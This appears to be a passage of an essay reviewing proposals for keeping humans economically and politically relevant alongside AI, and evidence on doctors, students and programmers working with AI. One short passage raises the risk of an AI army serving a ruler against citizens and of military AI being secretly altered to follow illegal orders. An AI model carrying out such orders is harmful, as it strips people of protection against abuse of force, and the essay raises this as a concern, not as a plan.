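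Competition would constantly tempt countries to ignore the limits, since any that did could gain a large economic and military advantage. Aguirre's best answer is that governments could enforce a limit through the handful of companies that make the specialized chips. This would work better for a few years than for a few decades, because the computing power needed for a given task keeps falling. A limit that is strict today would become loose unless governments kept lowering it. Connecting enough tools can also produce something that is no longer just a tool. Autonomy was one of AI's weak points when Aguirre was writing in early 2025, but by September 2026 OpenAI's agents could work on the Navier–Stokes problem for days.

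Drago and Laine also want companies to build tools that make people more productive, but they warn against giving any central authority control over who may develop AI. They think an authority that powerful could stop needing people. Aguirre's limits would require a good deal of central control, so the two plans conflict even though they have much the same aim.

Neither plan guarantees that many people will stay useful. A good enough tool lets one analyst do the work of ten, and the company may then dismiss the other nine.

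### Improving people and AI together

In December 2025, the AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster proposed training AI to do research alongside people, from choosing a question to running the experiments, so that both the people and the AI become more capable. They argue that this would be safer and bring faster progress than building AI that improves itself without human help, which is what many laboratories want.

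If they are right about the speed, laboratories give up very little by adopting the proposal, and competition will spread it because those that do will get ahead. But this holds only while a team of people and AI does better research than AI alone. In chess, that advantage shrank as engines improved. Once people slow the research down, a laboratory that keeps them involved loses time, and its rivals have a reason to leave people out.

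The proposal would also keep only a small number of people useful. There are very few AI researchers, and a government that needed them wouldn't necessarily need anyone else. The proposal might still benefit everyone by making AI safer, and the researchers could use their position to insist on protections for other people if they chose to.

### Requiring human approval

A government could also require a person to approve certain decisions, whether or not the person improves them. Suppose a bank's AI makes 10,000 lending decisions a day. If a person has to spend two minutes on each, the bank needs about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days. If it hires just one, that reviewer has less than three seconds per decision and will approve almost everything.

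Rules requiring human approval would mean higher fees and slower decisions for customers, and most of the gain would go to the human reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. Countries face the same pressure. If only some of them require human approval, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least control.

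The pressure is much weaker where there are few decisions and no competitors. A court doesn't lose business to foreign courts if it insists on human judges for criminal trials. A government could require a human officer to approve every arrest without making its exports more expensive. Rules like these would employ few people, but it would matter a great deal if those people refused to cooperate.

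For ordinary jobs, though, requiring approval that adds nothing seems odd. The bank's reviewers would be useful only because the law required their approval, and they would lose their jobs if the law changed. They would depend on votes and courts just as much as someone who received government payments, but unlike that person, they would have to spend all day reading loan applications.

### Ownership, votes and law

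The alternative is to accept that people may stop being useful and to protect them in other ways. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that if machines do most of the work, wages will no longer reliably give people a claim on what the economy produces. Ownership could give them that claim instead. At a return of 3 percent, Norway's oil fund could pay every Norwegian about $9,000 a year, and a fund that owned a large part of a much richer AI economy could pay far more.

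Drago and Laine object that a country that taxed AI to support its people might fall behind countries that didn't. This objection is weaker against payments than against approval rules, because payments don't slow the AI down. In the village where computers did nearly all the work, a 1 percent tax on their owners replaced everyone's wages many times over. A rival village without the tax would have only a slight advantage, unless the owners could easily move their computers there.

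Kulveit and colleagues raise a more serious problem. A government that lives on people's taxes depends on them. Redistribution would make up for their lost wages, but it would also make them depend on the government. This would give the government a powerful way to control them, because it could threaten to stop the payments of anyone who protested.

People would be better protected if they owned their shares outright. A government can cut a payment in an annual budget, but it would have to confiscate shares openly, and millions of owners would have the same reason to resist. Drago and Laine go further and hope that each person will eventually own AI agents that act for them and earn them money. The government would still tax people's income, so it would have a reason to want them to prosper. But if the owner adds nothing to the agent's work, the government could get the same revenue by taking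 over the agent.

All of this depends on someone enforcing property rights and election results, and the loss of human work may matter most there. Today a president who ignores an election needs soldiers and police to cooperate. They can refuse, and they have families among the people they would be ordered to attack. A president with an AI army wouldn't need their cooperation.

For this reason, it makes more sense to require human involvement in the army and police than in banks or law firms. A country could let AI do nearly all ordinary work, share out the income and still require people to carry out any use of force against its own citizens. Foreign competition makes this difficult, since a country might feel it had to automate its army to match its rivals, and a ruler could then turn that army on the public. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, but people would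 need a way to check that they had done so and that nobody had secretly changed the AI later.

Norway's history suggests making these arrangements early. Norwegians already had a working democracy when the oil money arrived, so they could decide together what to do with it. People in today's democracies can still strike, withhold taxes and refuse to serve, so they have the power to demand shares in AI companies and legal limits on automated force. Drago and Laine accept that tools for making people more productive can't keep them useful forever. They still want to keep people useful for longer, to give them more time to secure ownership and stronger institutions while governments need them.

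## Doctors who work with AI

Doctors who use AI usually make the final decision, and they usually have more time for it than a bank reviewer who gets three seconds per loan and adds nothing to the decision. Researchers have tested whether working with AI makes doctors' diagnoses more accurate, and whether doctors who are used to AI get worse at working without it.

### How AI divided up the mammograms

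In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women that compared this method with AI-supported reading.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors, reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. If each reading counts equally toward workload, about 12 percent of examinations still had two readers.

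| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, so with AI it is 6.4 out of 7.95. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

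Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel says it thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

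The result suggests that a second radiologist adds little to most examinations once AI has sorted them. We can't tell from it what the remaining radiologist adds, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and followed the women's records for 39 months. The AI alone caught 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Out of every 1,000 women without cancer, the AI would have wrongly flagged 57 and the first radiologist 48. But the British service also uses a second reader, so the study compared the AI with only part of the human process. When the researchers connected the AI to 12 working sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold for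 flagging a mammogram because the new cases differed from the old ones. People are still needed to notice such problems, but that takes far fewer of them than reading every scan.

AI already does some narrow tasks without a specialist. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye damage. In a trial of 900 people, the system caught 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others.

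### Doctors with a language model and the model alone

Diagnosing a patient from a written description is a more open-ended task. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Half the doctors used the language model GPT-4, and half used only their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used the model scored their reasoning. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 percent.

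Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors might have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

Doctors gained more from AI in later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two of them. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

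These trials probably favor the AI, because a written case leaves out much of a doctor's work. Someone has already talked to the patient, done the examination and decided which details belong in the description. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* tested a language model during real appointments, where clinicians still had to do all this. The 2025 study found that the AI reduced treatment errors by 12.7 percent, as judged by physicians who reviewed the records. This is good evidence that AI helps clinicians, but it doesn't show whether they add anything to what the AI can do.

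### When teams beat both of their members

The meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned at the start, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers medicine and many other fields. It compares each team of people and AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. It reports the difference as Hedges' $g$, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A negative $g$ means the team did worse.

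| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | –0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | –0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | –0.54 |

The gain in creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work, a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance.

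The experiments in that review mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which includes language models, using 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, by 0.35. Teams that divided the work did better than those that didn't. AI agents did nearly all the work for this review, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The agents may have made mistakes, but the result agrees with the earlier review, which people did.

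The average loss may be somewhat exaggerated. When a person and an AI are about equally good, luck helps decide which scores higher in an experiment, so the higher score tends to overstate how good the winner is. A hospital also has to choose between them before it knows the results.

Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the studies in the 2024 review and found that teams tended to do better when participants were told whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. The finding is tentative because the studies also differed in other ways. But it should worry hospitals, because a radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning may never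 learn that another hospital found the cancer a year later.

### When overruling the AI helps

Suppose an AI diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 900 right. A doctor reviews all the diagnoses and overrules 100 of them. Whether the doctor helps depends on whether the doctor is right more often than the AI in those 100 cases.

| | Doctor right | AI right | Neither right | Correct diagnoses out of 1,000 |
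|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 30 | 60 | 10 | 870 |
| Doctor B | 55 | 30 | 15 | 925 |

In general,

$$\text{team accuracy} = \text{AI accuracy} + r(d-a),$$

where $r$ is the share of cases in which the doctor overrules the AI, $d$ is how often the doctor is right in those cases, and $a$ is how often the AI is. The doctor helps only if $d$ is greater than $a$.

Doctor B can improve the result without being better than the AI overall. B might get only 800 diagnoses right working alone but know which cases to take over. But people who are worse at a task also tend to be worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. In one study described by Vaccaro and colleagues, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, and together they were right 69 percent of the time. In the same study, people classifying photographs of birds were right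 81 percent of the time alone, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

Doctors find it harder to improve on an AI's diagnoses as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the doctor overrules it 50 times, at least 30 of the overruled diagnoses were right. Even a doctor who corrects all 20 mistakes therefore introduces 30 new ones. A doctor who overrules the AI more than twice as often as it is wrong will always lower the overall accuracy.

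That may still be good for patients, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. If the 20 correct decisions each catch a cancer and the 30 wrong ones each lead to an unnecessary scan, most people would want the doctor to keep overruling the AI.

Doctors can also overrule AI too rarely. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice. In another trial, wrong advice misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

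Giving doctors more reason to trust an AI can also lead them to accept more of its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with a language model. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician accepted the correction 34 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 percent of the time with one. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92 percent of the time without a citation and only 35 percent of the time with one. At these rates, citations improve the results only if the model is right in more than 57 percent of the cases where exactly one of the two is right.

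### The Polish colonoscopy study

A doctor who is losing skill will find it harder to tell when the AI is wrong. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can watch the video and mark possible growths on the screen, but someone still has to steer the camera. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised this rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent.

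Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centers introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The same 19 doctors did all of them, and each had already done more than 2,000.

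The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and motivated when they have to work without it.

But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they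 had used AI. The study has no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also changed, and the researchers adjusted for age and sex but couldn't adjust for everything. The detection rate fell most at the center where it had started highest, as we would expect if that rate had been partly luck.

The results with the AI switched on strengthen these doubts. A trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors had lost skill only when working without it, their assisted rate should have been well above the original 28.4 percent, but it was 25.3 percent. Either the doctors were looking less carefully even with the AI on, or something about the patients or the workload had lowered detection both with and without it. We can't tell which from the study, but the second explanation would mean that AI caused less of the drop than it first appears.

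The number of advanced adenomas found per patient barely changed. Doctors found six cancers in unassisted colonoscopies before AI was introduced and eight afterwards, too few to support any conclusion.

### Later studies and signs of learning

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. It counted the colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

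| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their later detection rate was 36.3 percent, but almost all of the improvement disappears after adjusting for which doctors did the colonoscopies. The three who had found the fewest growths at the start did very few colonoscopies in the last period, which raised the group's average. Neither group showed a clear lasting gain or loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's figure was 0.69, which is below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

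Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who switch back and forth might keep their ability but develop a bad habit of relying on markings that aren't there when the AI is off. They might then recover once the AI is gone for good.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), counts against even that explanation. One hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. But doctors usually improve with three years of practice, which could have hidden a modest loss.

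The best evidence that AI teaches doctors something comes from *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the other group in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, though many of the times were missing. The AI's frequent alerts during training may have taught them to search carefully.

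This study is weaker than its 6,000 patients suggest, because it compares only six doctors, and one talented trainee could account for much of the difference. Studies of students and programmers test more directly whether beginners in general learn well with AI.

The evidence so far doesn't establish that AI makes doctors permanently better or worse at colonoscopy. A temporary drop in performance on days without AI is plausible and worth guarding against.

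### What a hospital would have to measure

To find out what its doctors add, a hospital could record four things for each scan: the doctor's opinion before seeing the AI's, the AI's opinion, the final decision and what the patient turned out to have. It could then compare the doctor alone, the AI alone and the two together, a comparison that is missing for correspondence chess. It could also calculate $d$ and $a$ for the cases in which the doctor overruled the AI.

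The patient's true condition is the hardest to establish. If a doctor dismisses the AI's warning and nobody does a biopsy, the hospital has to follow the patient for a year or more to learn who was right. It would also have to follow some patients whom both the doctor and the AI had cleared. Asking other doctors to judge the records is quicker but unreliable. In the primary care study, agreement among physicians about whether a clinician had made an error scored only 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

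To find out what happens to doctors' skill, the hospital would need to switch the AI off on randomly chosen days and compare the results with those from before it arrived. It would also need a comparison group that hadn't yet received the AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at American veterans' hospitals that received AI devices and slipped from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at those that didn't, which makes it much less likely that a general change in patients or working conditions caused the improvement. The Polish study had no comparison group. A hospital network could create one by introducing AI at its sites in random order.

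To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in doctors' adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a study needs about 820 unassisted colonoscopies before the AI arrives and another 820 afterwards, even ignoring differences between doctors. To detect a drop half that size, it needs about 3,400 in each period. A hospital couldn't judge an individual doctor this way within a few months, but it could test each doctor once a year on the same set of recorded examinations, with the AI off. Repeating the test after several weeks without AI would help to show whether a decline was a habit or a more lasting loss of skill.

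Sánchez proposes that hospitals also track how often doctors overrule the AI. A falling rate is hard to interpret alone, since it could mean that the AI has improved or that doctors have stopped checking its answers. Adding a few recorded cases in which the AI's answer is known to be wrong would help hospitals tell which.

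## Students and programmers who learn with AI

Students and junior programmers who use AI risk never acquiring a skill, rather than losing one they already have, as experienced doctors might. Researchers can test for this by letting only some learners practice with AI, then giving everyone the same test without it.

### High-school mathematics in Turkey

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, run at a large Turkish high school in late 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classrooms practiced mathematics problems and then took a test. One group practiced with only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but with instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints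 instead of answers.

| | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% more | No different |

A student who would have solved 4 practice problems alone therefore solved about 6 with the plain chatbot and 9 with the tutor, but learned less with the chatbot than alone, and no more with the tutor. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the test.

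The plain chatbot also got about half of the problems wrong, whereas the researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions. The chatbot's mistakes may explain some of the harm, and current models would make far fewer. But many students just asked for the answer, and a more accurate chatbot would let them get more practice problems right that way.

### Physics at Harvard

A Harvard trial, reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), had a much more encouraging result. In the trial, 194 physics students studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the next. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor and the other in class, so the comparison didn't depend on one group being better at physics.

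The class set a high standard for comparison because students worked on problems together and got feedback from experienced instructors. The tutor used the same activities and the feedback notes prepared for the class. According to KQED, it also encouraged students to try a problem before it showed the answer.

On a test without AI, students scored between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations higher after using the tutor, depending on how the researchers calculated the effect. Even the lower figure would move an average student ahead of about three quarters of the class. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor and 60 in class, and they felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor.

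This is a very large effect, but there were only two lessons, and the students took the test soon after each. Students using the AI could also work at their own pace, as they could with good written exercises, and the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of self-pacing. Kestin doesn't think AI tutors should replace teachers.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, tested 52 professional programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with it, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

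The programmers with AI scored about 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it about 65 percent. (The paper gives the gap as 17 percent, but 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is about 15 percent.) The gap was largest in debugging (working out why code fails). The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to debug.

Working without AI took little extra time. The AI group averaged about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did. The group without AI also rated its own learning higher, so the programmers who used AI, unlike the Turkish students, seem to have had some sense of what they had missed.

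Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How programmers used the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
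| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the group without AI, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged 33 percent. The 86 percent figure comes from only two people. Also, nobody assigned the programmers to these patterns, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

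### Larger and longer trials

Those three experiments lasted hours or weeks. By late 2026, several trials had followed thousands of students for longer.

| Where | Students | What the comparison group had | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 universities, mostly American | 7,200 | The same kinds of courses without the new AI tools | +0.26 to +0.32 |
| Sierra Leone, grades 7 and 8 | 1,763 | Usual mathematics lessons | +0.26 |
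| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | Low-performing students | Other math software and small-group teaching | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| University of Maryland | 2,379 | Courses without the AI tutor | –0.29 to –0.37 |

An effect of 0.26 takes a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

The first row comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. These included coaches that ask questions, extra exam practice, and role-play with simulated managers or clients. Randomly chosen courses got the tools a term before the others, and most exams were supervised and on paper. The trial shows that instructor-designed AI can help students learn, but not which tools helped. Instructors may also have taught with more energy because they had just built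 something new, which could explain part of the improvement.

The Sierra Leone trial is the best recent evidence from a poor country. In Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers used a tutoring mode of Google's AI in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teacher set the goal, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had found. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organization wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used the AI. The estimated gain is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained more, although Google and Fab AI had hoped to help weaker students most. A student who started one standard deviation above average gained an estimated 0.45 or so, compared with about 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below.

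In a Maryland trial, Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* found that an AI tutor built into a course lowered students' grades. Students' activity on the course website fell even more, by 0.90 standard deviations, so they seem to have used the tutor in place of the readings and exercises. In the trial across 19 universities, by contrast, engagement did not detectably change. The Maryland trial had only 30 instructors, so differences between them could explain some of the result, and the estimate across all courses is only weakly significant.

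Two other 2026 trials reported encouraging results that are harder to interpret. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance exam. It had no group that practiced alone, so students might have gained almost as much without a tutor. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found that students in England who revised science with an AI platform scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. But 31 percent of the students never took the final test, and the comparison group lost more students than the AI group.

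The largest trial had 28,833 students in an online economics course in Turkey. Personalized messages from an AI raised midterm scores a little and made students more likely to sit the final exam, but didn't significantly change their scores on it. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), the AI Hub for Education's review of 52 studies, summarizes the trial.

Very few trials have tested learners months later. In one that Walker and colleagues describe, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days afterwards. Those who had used ChatGPT did worse. They had also studied for only 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others, so much of the difference may come from studying less.

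The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. It compared how their scores changed as they took up AI at different times, rather than assigning AI use at random. Homework scores rose by 18 percent and homework time fell by 30 percent. Scores on monthly exams taken without AI fell by 20 percent within six months. Scores fell by 18 percent on the high-school entrance exam and by 24 percent on the college entrance exam, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

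These losses are alarming if AI caused them. Students who used AI more had larger losses, from about 5 percent for up to an hour a week to 30 percent for five hours or more, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. But a student who is losing interest in school might both start handing homework to an AI and do worse in exams, which would produce the same pattern. The study is a good reason to run a two-year randomized trial.

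### One exercise, done twice

Most of these results make sense if people learn the steps they do themselves. Suppose a student has to find the original price of a jacket that costs $84 after a 30 percent discount.

A student using an answer-giving system pastes in the question. The AI replies that the original price was $120 and shows the working, and the student copies it down.

With a tutoring system, the student has to try first. For example, a student is asked for the original price of an item that costs $84 after a 30 percent discount. The student adds 30 percent to $84 and gets $109.20, which is a common mistake. The tutor suggests checking the answer by taking 30 percent off $109.20, which gives $76.44 instead of $84. The tutor then asks which price the shop took the 30 percent from. The student realizes that it was the original price, so $84 must be 70 percent of it.

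| Step | Answer-giving system | Tutoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Make a first attempt | Nobody | **Student** |
| Find out that the attempt is wrong | Nobody | **Student**, after a suggestion |
| See that $84 is 70 percent of the original price | AI | **Student**, after a question |
| Write $0.7x = 84$ | AI | **Student** |
| Solve it to get $x = 120$ | AI | **Student** |
| Check that 30 percent off $120 is $84 | Nobody | **Student** |
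| Write down the answer | **Student** | **Student** |

A later test includes a problem about an electricity bill that rose by 20 percent to $96. The old bill was $80, but a student who copied the AI's answer to the jacket problem may well take 20 percent off $96 and get $76.80. The student never found out that this method is wrong, because the AI solved the jacket problem before the student could make the same mistake there.

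The student could also use the answer-giving system as a tutor: try the problem first, ask why the answer is $120, and then solve a similar problem alone. How people use an AI can therefore matter more than what kind of AI it is.

### Hints, attempts and choices

In several studies, how much students learned depended on how they used AI. In China, the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80 percent of AI users who finished homework unusually fast with unusually high scores, while those who spent as long on it as non-users lost little. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American college students study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Students with AI learned more, and some of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted better among those who used AI for explanations than among those who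 had it draft the essay. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) found no overall effect of AI among 572 students, but those who pasted practice questions into the chatbot did worse on the exam.

All these people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so researchers have to assign people to different versions to find out what a designer should do. The results of those experiments are much less clear-cut.

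Hints worked better than answers in Turkey, but in an experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. The two results may be compatible. The American students got this feedback on work they had submitted, so they had already done some thinking, and a clear explanation may then help more than another hint. Teachers also helped write the guidance in Turkey, while the AI wrote its own in the American experiment.

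Most of the instructors in the 19-university trial required students to make an attempt before getting help from AI. But in a study of 97 graduate students, making some of them write their own debugging hints before seeing the AI's didn't significantly raise their scores on a later test.

One promising idea is to give students a reason to want the explanation. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee a math practice lesson, with or without an AI tutor. Some also had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, so getting past one question with help wasn't enough. Among these students, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later than those without it on the kind of question they had practiced, but no higher on a kind they hadn't. The gain was small and only marginally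 significant. The tutor had no clear benefit for students who didn't have to get three in a row.

There is fairly good evidence that students learn little when an AI does their thinking, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to get them to do the thinking themselves.

### The calculator argument

A common reply is that none of this matters if the AI is always available. Hardly any adults can work out a square root by hand, and few mind, because they have calculators. Testing people without the AI might be as artificial as testing a carpenter without a saw.

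The reply works when the tool is reliable, is available whenever the person needs it, and gives results the person can check without the skill it replaces. Calculators do very well on all three. They almost never make mistakes, they cost little, and they work without an internet connection. People do press the wrong keys, but someone who can estimate that 48 × 21 is about 1,000 will notice if the display shows 10,080. Making that estimate takes some feeling for numbers, but it doesn't require long multiplication.

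Bastani and colleagues argue that learning still matters because generative AI is fallible and its users must check what it produces. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers with AI fell furthest behind those without it in debugging, the skill they would need to find mistakes in the AI's code. People may also lose access to AI, since a company can raise its prices or withdraw a model, and some employers don't allow staff to send confidential work to outside services.

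But these are facts about present AI, and they differ between tasks. A programmer can often check code by running it, and mathematicians can now have a computer check a proof that they couldn't have written. Where automatic checks are good, the calculator argument gets stronger as models improve. It is weakest where a mistake would look convincing to someone without the skill, as in a legal argument or a diagnosis.

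The argument also treats each skill separately, though people often need one skill to learn another. A student can still learn algebra while using a calculator for 7 × 8, but will find it very hard to learn calculus if AI does all the algebra, even if nobody ever asks them to solve an equation by hand again. Schools have mostly taught arithmetic before allowing calculators, and the same approach would be reasonable for AI.

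If the AI is reliable, always available and needs no skilled checking, a person without the skill can get just as much done. But that person adds nothing to the AI's work on the task, so the calculator argument doesn't help anyone who hopes to stay useful to AI.

### Do people want to be taught?

An AI tutor that makes students think has to compete with chatbots that give them answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on the two-year trial in Tennessee, where students used the practice site Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach rather than give answers. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in just 17 percent of sessions where they got something wrong. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The students gained about as much as others have gained from Khan Academy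 without AI.

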